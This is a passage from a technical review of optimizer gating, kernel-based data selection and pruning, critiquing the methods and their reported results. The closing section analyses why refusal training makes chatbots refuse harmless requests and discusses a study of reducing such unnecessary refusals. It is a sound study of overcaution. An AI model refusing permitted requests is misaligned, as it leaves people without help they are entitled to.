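Here $\bar g_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the mean and variance of parameter $k$'s gradient over the batch, and $p_k$ is the optimizer's usual scaling. The gate $q_k$ lies between 0, which stops the parameter from moving, and 1, which leaves its update unchanged. The sum is largest when $q_k$ is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 everywhere else. The rule is therefore to update parameter $k$ only if

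$$\bar g_k^2>\frac{\sigma_k^2}{b-1}.$$

For the batch of three gradients used earlier, (1, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 2), the gate skips the first parameter and updates the second:

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient entries | 1, 1, −1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Squared mean | 1/9 | 1 |
| Variance divided by $b-1$ | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| Contribution to agreement | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| Decision | Skip | Update |

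Skipping the first parameter raises the estimated agreement from 1/3 to 2/3. Litman and Guo also derive a version that can keep or drop any direction in parameter space, not just single parameters. In this batch it keeps the direction (1, 2), and the estimate rises to 1. The gradients are the same in all three cases, so the estimate rises only because the rule has more options for what to keep or drop.

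The right-hand side of the rule estimates the sampling variance of the mean gradient. The gate is therefore a lenient significance test, which a parameter passes if its mean gradient is more than one standard error from zero. If the noise is normally distributed and the batch is large, a parameter whose true gradient is zero passes about 32% of the time.

### The held-out example helps to choose the gate

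The gate violates the earlier condition that the preconditioner must not depend on the batch, because every example affects which parameters move, including the one the leave-one-out step is supposed to exclude.

The batch of three shows how much this can matter. A proper leave-one-out test would choose the gate using only two of the examples, step on those two, and measure the effect on the third. The table gives the resulting first-order improvements per unit of learning rate.

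| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Gate chosen with all three examples | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Gate chosen without the held-out example | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1/3 |

When example 3 is held out, the other two agree on the first parameter, so the gate updates it, which raises the loss on example 3. Two of the decisions in the last row are ties, which the rule treats as failures. If the gate let ties through, the average would be 1/3, the same as without a gate. Three examples are too few to judge whether the gate is useful, but they show that its estimate of 2/3 is not a leave-one-out result.

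A larger batch reduces each example's influence on the gate but doesn't remove the selection bias described earlier. If a parameter's true gradient is zero and the noise is normally distributed, its estimated contribution after gating averages 0.48 times the variance of the mean gradient instead of zero.

### Why the gate gains nothing at first order

Fixing the gate before drawing the batch would restore the theorem but remove the reason for the gate. If $\mu_k$ is the population gradient for parameter $k$, the expected agreement is then

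$$\sum_k q_k\,p_k\,\mu_k^2 .$$

No term in this sum is negative, so closing a gate can only reduce the expected first-order improvement or leave it unchanged.

A gate chosen on the same batch skips updates whose mean gradient is small, whether or not the sign is correct. This can block updates that point the wrong way, but if the noise is symmetric and bell-shaped, even a small mean gradient is more likely to have the right sign than the wrong one, so skipping it loses progress on average. For a parameter whose true gradient equals one standard error, the gate loses about 13% of the expected first-order improvement.

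Litman and Guo defend the cutoff by arguing that for any parameter below it, some adversarial loss curvature would make the update increase population risk at first order. This doesn't resolve the objection, because curvature enters only at second order, and the expected first-order change from updating a parameter is $-\eta\,p_k\mu_k^2$, which is never positive. An individual batch can push a parameter the wrong way, but this can also happen above the cutoff.

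### A possible gain from less noise

The gate could still help at second order, where noise in the gradient does increase the expected loss. Suppose the population loss has curvature $h_k$ along parameter $k$, the parameters don't interact, and the batch mean has variance $\tau_k^2$. A plain gradient step on this parameter changes the expected loss by

$$-\eta\,\mu_k^2+\frac{\eta^2h_k}{2}\bigl(\mu_k^2+\tau_k^2\bigr).$$

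This has the same form as Amir's condition for a noisy step. If $\eta h_k$ is below 2, skipping the parameter lowers the expected loss exactly when

$$\frac{\mu_k^2}{\tau_k^2}<\frac{\eta h_k}{2-\eta h_k}.$$

| $\eta h_k$ | Signal-to-noise ratio below which skipping helps |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 |

The best cutoff therefore depends on the learning rate and the curvature, but the gate uses neither. With a small learning rate, almost every parameter with a nonzero gradient is worth updating. Skipping an update helps only in directions where the step is large for the curvature.

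The rule for a single batch also removes noise inefficiently. For a parameter with a true gradient of zero, it blocks 68% of updates but removes only about 20% of the second-order increase in loss, because the updates it lets through are the largest.

Noise in a parameter matters only if it affects predictions. Amir shows that the same gradient noise can do immediate harm under one test distribution but not under another. The gate measures how noisy each parameter's gradient is, but not how much that noise changes the predictions, so it may skip parameters whose noise is harmless.

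### The version built on Adam

Computing the variance exactly would require a separate gradient for every example in the batch. Litman and Guo's practical algorithm avoids this by tracking how the batch gradient varies from step to step. Besides Adam's two running averages, it stores a third:

$$s_t=\rho\,s_{t-1}+(1-\rho)\,(g_t-m_{t-1})^2 ,$$

where $g_t$ is the current batch gradient, $m_{t-1}$ is Adam's running mean from the previous step, and $\rho$ sets how quickly old values fade. After the usual correction for starting the averages at zero, the algorithm computes a soft gate for each parameter:

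$$q=\frac{\delta}{\delta+\lambda_{\text{pop}}\,\hat s+\varepsilon},\qquad \delta=\max(\hat m^2-\alpha\hat s,\,0).$$

It then multiplies Adam's update by $q$. The constant $\lambda_{\text{pop}}$ controls how gradually the gate opens, $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\alpha$ sets the cutoff. Litman and Guo set $\alpha=1$ for fresh data and $\alpha=b/(n-b)$ for batches from a fixed dataset of $n$ examples.

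This gate differs considerably from the single-batch gate because it compares an average over many batches with the noise in one batch. With Adam's common setting of 0.9 for the running mean, a constant true gradient and independent noise, the variance of $\hat m$ is one nineteenth of the variance of a single-batch gradient. At $\alpha=1$, a parameter with a true gradient of zero passes only if its running mean is at least about 4.5 of its own standard deviations from zero.

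| Gate | Share of pure-noise parameters that pass |
|---|---|
| Exact rule on one large batch | 32% |
| Running averages, $\alpha=1$ | Less than 0.001% |
| Running averages, $\alpha=0.01$ | 65% |

The last row corresponds to batches of about 100 from a dataset of 10,000. The practical gate can be far stricter or far more lenient than the rule it approximates, depending on $\alpha$. Litman and Guo don't report which value of $\alpha$ they used in each experiment, so it is hard to tell whether a stricter or a more lenient gate produced their results.

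The stored variance also includes changes in the gradient that don't come from sampling. At the edge of stability, the gradient along the sharpest direction reverses from step to step even when every step uses the whole dataset. If a parameter's gradient alternates between +1 and −1, the magnitude of its running mean settles at about 0.05 and its running variance at about 1.1, so the gate closes at $\alpha=1$. The gate may therefore also improve training by damping oscillations. An improvement from this added stability would not be evidence that the gate separates shared structure from noise.

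### A possible gain on replayed data

The most plausible benefit of the gate is that it slows memorization when training goes through the same data many times. Suppose only one example in the batch has a nonzero gradient for some parameter, with a value of 1. The squared mean is then $1/b^2$, and so is the variance divided by $b-1$, so the parameter's agreement is zero and the exact rule skips it. Ordinary training would move this parameter every time the example came up, until the network had memorized the example's label.

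If the label is wrong, skipping the parameter prevents harm. But the gate can't distinguish a wrong label from a rare correct one. Suppose 10 of 10,000 training examples share a pattern, and only they have gradients for a certain parameter. When one of them appears in a random batch of 100, it is the only one of the 10 in the batch about 91% of the time, and the gate then blocks its update to that parameter. The version with running averages can combine evidence from different batches, but a rare pattern still produces a mean that is small compared with its variance.

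This explanation fits the kernel account because it relies on the difference between self-terms and pairwise terms. However, it applies when the network has already seen its examples, and the link between off-diagonal agreement and population risk no longer holds in that case. The link does hold with fresh data, but there the gate has no first-order advantage.

Litman and Guo's adjustment of $\alpha$ for a fixed dataset converts the variation between batches into the leave-one-out penalty for the whole dataset. This corrects how much noise the gate subtracts, but the network's parameters still depend on the replayed examples, so the adjustment doesn't restore the link.

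### Results against AdamW

Litman and Guo's main experiments compare the gate with AdamW on tasks where ordinary training fits noise or is slow to generalize.

| Task and measure | AdamW | With the gate | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular division, steps to 95% held-out accuracy | 29,450 | 5,950 | Not stated |
| Noisy differential equation, iterations to a relative error of 0.40 | 3,300 | 1,400 | 3 |
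| DPO with swapped preferences, final reward accuracy | 56.6% | 64.1% | 3 |

In the first task, a two-layer transformer learns to divide numbers modulo 97 from a quarter of all possible problems. Such networks often fit their training examples early but solve new problems much later, a delay known as grokking. The training set has about 2,300 problems, so a run of 5,950 steps repeats them. The result is therefore evidence about repeated data and doesn't test the theorem for fresh batches.

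Weight decay could also explain part of the speed-up. The gate scales down Adam's update, but weight decay still shrinks every parameter towards zero at the usual rate. If that rate is 0.1% per step, a parameter whose gate stays closed for 1,000 steps falls to 37% of its original size. Litman and Guo kept the optimizer's settings the same in both runs. Some explanations of grokking attribute the delay to weight decay and the size of the weights, so the comparison also needs an AdamW baseline with stronger weight decay.

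Another reason for caution about this measure is that an optimizer could shorten the grokking delay by speeding up slowly learned patterns, without distinguishing signal from noise. Amir proves that grokking can occur even with a frozen kernel, simply because training fits some patterns much faster than others. In continuous-time training, a pattern with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller takes 100 times as long to learn.

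Accuracy can also jump while the loss hardly changes. Suppose a classifier's output should be 1 on every test example, and any positive output counts as correct. Moving all outputs from −0.01 to 0.01 raises accuracy from 0 to 100% but lowers the loss, half the squared error, only from 0.510 to 0.490. Amir constructs training runs in which the whole rise in accuracy takes an arbitrarily short time and the loss changes arbitrarily little over that time. A method that reaches 95% accuracy five times faster therefore may not reach a low test loss five times faster.

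The second task uses a neural network to solve an equation for a wave moving at constant speed, given noisy measurements of its starting shape. Litman and Guo tried four learning rates for AdamW, so this baseline is stronger than the one for modular division.

| Method | Best relative error | Iterations to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, full version | 0.249 | 1,400 |
| Gate, without warmup | 0.298 | 2,500 |
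| AdamW, learning rate 0.001 | 0.405 | Over 8,000, reached in one of three runs |
| AdamW, learning rate 0.0001 | 0.309 | 3,300 |
| AdamW, learning rate 0.00005 | 0.336 | 6,100 |
| AdamW, learning rate 0.000015 | 0.726 | Not reached |

The full version needed 2.4 times fewer iterations than the best AdamW run, but only 1.3 times fewer without warmup, so much of the improvement depends on the warmup. The best error was only slightly lower, at 0.298 compared with 0.309. AdamW's best learning rate was a tenth of the next higher rate tested, so a rate in between could have narrowed the difference further.

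The third task trains Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on preference pairs after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 30% of them. At the start of DPO, swapping a pair exactly reverses its gradient. The mean gradient therefore falls to $0.7-0.3=0.4$ of its value with clean labels, and the average pairwise term between distinct pairs falls to 16% of its clean value. The gate should handle this kind of noise well, because the swaps weaken the information that examples share but don't change the self-terms, which measure each example's effect on itself.

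Reward accuracy is the share of held-out pairs, here with correct labels, in which the trained model ranks the preferred response higher. Guessing would give 50%, so the rise from 56.6% to 64.1% roughly doubles the margin over chance. The model also stayed about three times closer to the reference model, measured by the average size of the change in its rewards.

The gate can only shrink updates, so a lower learning rate for AdamW would probably reduce this drift too. But smaller steps alone would not obviously explain why the model also learned faster with the gate, taking 75 steps to reach and keep an accuracy of 55%, compared with 225 for AdamW. The faster learning makes the DPO result stronger evidence for the gate than lower drift alone would be, though tuning AdamW's learning rate separately would make the comparison more convincing.

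Litman and Guo found similar benefits when they trained one network to predict a chaotic system from noisy measurements and another to reconstruct an image from noisy pixels. With AdamW, both networks improved at first and then got worse as they began to fit the noise, but the gated optimizer prevented this decline. In most of these tasks, many examples share a regular pattern and the noise is independent for each example, which is ideal for the gate. A dataset with rare but correct examples would be a harder test.

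These experiments are good initial evidence that the gate can help with noisy data, but they come from the researchers who proposed it and don't show why it works. An independent replication could separate the possible explanations by adding one control that closes the same share of gates at random and another that computes the gate from a separate batch. Running both controls on fresh and on replayed data would show whether the gate has to detect agreement between examples or smaller updates are enough.

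### Choosing training data with the starting kernel

Kernel values can also help choose training examples. Wang and colleagues, whose measurements of the kernel's directional stability are described above, use the starting kernel to find general training data that might help a language model in a specialized field. Their method, NTK-Selector, starts with a small set of examples from the field and a collection of 1.8 million general instructions with worked answers.

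The method first represents every text by the model's average hidden state. It keeps the general examples that are most often among the nearest neighbours of the specialized ones. For each remaining candidate $c$, it then computes the average kernel value with the specialized examples $a$ in the set $D$:

$$\text{score}(c)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{a\in D}\tilde K_{ac},$$

where $\tilde K_{ac}$ is the rescaled sum-of-logits kernel. To save memory, the method uses only gradients for the LoRA weights, which make up about 0.5% of the full gradient in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and shortens them by random projection. The highest-scoring candidates become additional training data.

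In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues added 9,000 selected examples to 1,000 from the specialized field. This improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct by an average of 8.7 points and Qwen3-8B by 5.1 across medicine, finance, law and psychology. Fine-tuning on the specialized examples alone improved them by only 0.8 and 0.9 points. Adding randomly chosen general examples also helped consistently, so part of the gain came from having more data of any kind. NTK-Selector did better than random selection and than LESS, an earlier method that selects data by comparing loss gradients.

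These results support NTK-Selector as a practical method but are weak evidence for the kernel formula. The score contains no residuals, so a high value means that training on the candidate would strongly change the outputs on the specialized examples, but not that the change would be in the right direction. In the digit classifier at the start of training, for example, a high kernel value between two images with different labels made a gradient step on one more harmful to the other.

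The average can also hide differences that determine what the model learns. In the earlier two-class example, the later kernel was 11 for texts from the same class and 10 for texts from different classes. If the specialized set contains both classes equally, every candidate scores 10.5. The score also grows with the size of a candidate's gradient, so examples that strongly affect all outputs can score higher than examples that are particularly relevant.

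Even if the starting kernel predicted training poorly, NTK-Selector could still succeed by finding texts that resemble the specialized examples in format or style of reasoning. A direct test would take a single step on each candidate and compare the resulting change in loss on the specialized examples with that candidate's score.

### Removing similar examples

An older approach uses kernel similarity to remove data instead of adding it. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *lpNTK*, include the labels in the kernel but replace each residual by its signs. Let $s(y)$ have −1 for every class except the correct one, where it has +1. Their labelled kernel for a classifier with $p$ classes is

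$$\kappa_{ac}=\frac1p\,s(y_a)^\top K_{ac}\,s(y_c).$$

The labelled kernel leaves out the size of the residuals because they shrink as the network learns. With their size included, two examples that the network fits perfectly would have a pairwise kernel term of zero even if they were almost identical. In the labelled kernel they remain similar, which is more useful for finding duplicates, but this kernel no longer predicts the effect of the next gradient step.

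Replacing residuals with signs can reverse the predicted effect. In the untrained digit classifier, the labelled kernel is $k$ for two images of the same digit and $0.6k$ for images of different digits, while the exact pairwise terms are $0.9k$ and $-0.1k$. The labelled kernel therefore wrongly predicts that a step on a 4 lowers the loss on a 9, and vice versa. To predict which examples the network forgets, Guo and colleagues use a variant with $1-1/p$ for the correct class and $-1/p$ for the others. These values are the residuals of an untrained classifier with their signs flipped, and they give pairwise terms with the correct signs in the digit example.

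They first tested whether an example is difficult in itself or because of the other examples in the training set. They defined difficulty as the example's training loss summed over all epochs. They trained ResNet-18 on 4,096 CIFAR-10 images per class, then on smaller subsets of the same images.

| Images per class in the subset | Correlation with difficulty in the full set |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.86 |
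| 256 | 0.61 |
| 64 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.04 |

The falling correlation shows that difficulty depends heavily on the rest of the training set. We would expect this if examples affect each other through shared parameters, but the experiment doesn't test the kernel in particular, because it doesn't use kernel values.

In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues used the labelled kernel to group the training images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and picked the central image of the largest group in each class. They then added images that were very similar, moderately similar or dissimilar to it according to the kernel. Over 100 random seeds, the central image was easiest to learn with the very similar images and hardest with the dissimilar ones. The kernel therefore predicted the effect of a change to the training data. Other measures of similarity might have predicted the same order,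 since images with similar gradients often look alike.

Guo and colleagues also report that removing part of the largest group doesn't reduce accuracy on new images and can improve it. They argue that an example is redundant if its kernel value with another example is higher than its kernel value with itself. This is reasonable for a single step, because training on the other example lowers the first example's loss more than training on the first example itself.

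The argument can fail over a full training run. In the linear example from the beginning, the kernel value is 3 between $c$ and $a$ and 1 between $c$ and itself, so $c$ would count as redundant. But gradient descent from zero on $a$ alone converges to the parameters (0.3, 0.1), where the model fits $a$ and outputs only 0.3 on $c$, whose target is 1. Successful pruning is therefore evidence that the dataset contains many near-duplicates and that the labelled kernel can identify them, but it doesn't confirm the one-step formula.

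### Reducing unnecessary refusals

The kernel formula also suggests why training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones. Suppose the chatbot can either refuse or answer, and gives each response a probability of 0.5 on two similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless. If the kernel block between the requests is $k$ times the identity, a gradient step towards refusing the harmful one raises the loss on answering the harmless one by about $0.5\eta k$. Making the model represent the two requests more differently could reduce this side effect by reducing $k$.

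*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, whose first-token kernel analysis appeared earlier, studies unnecessary refusals of harmless requests. Fewer of these refusals after training would support the training method. To confirm the kernel explanation, researchers would also have to show that the kernel blocks between harmful and harmless requests shrank, and that the shrinkage predicted which harmless requests the model stopped refusing.
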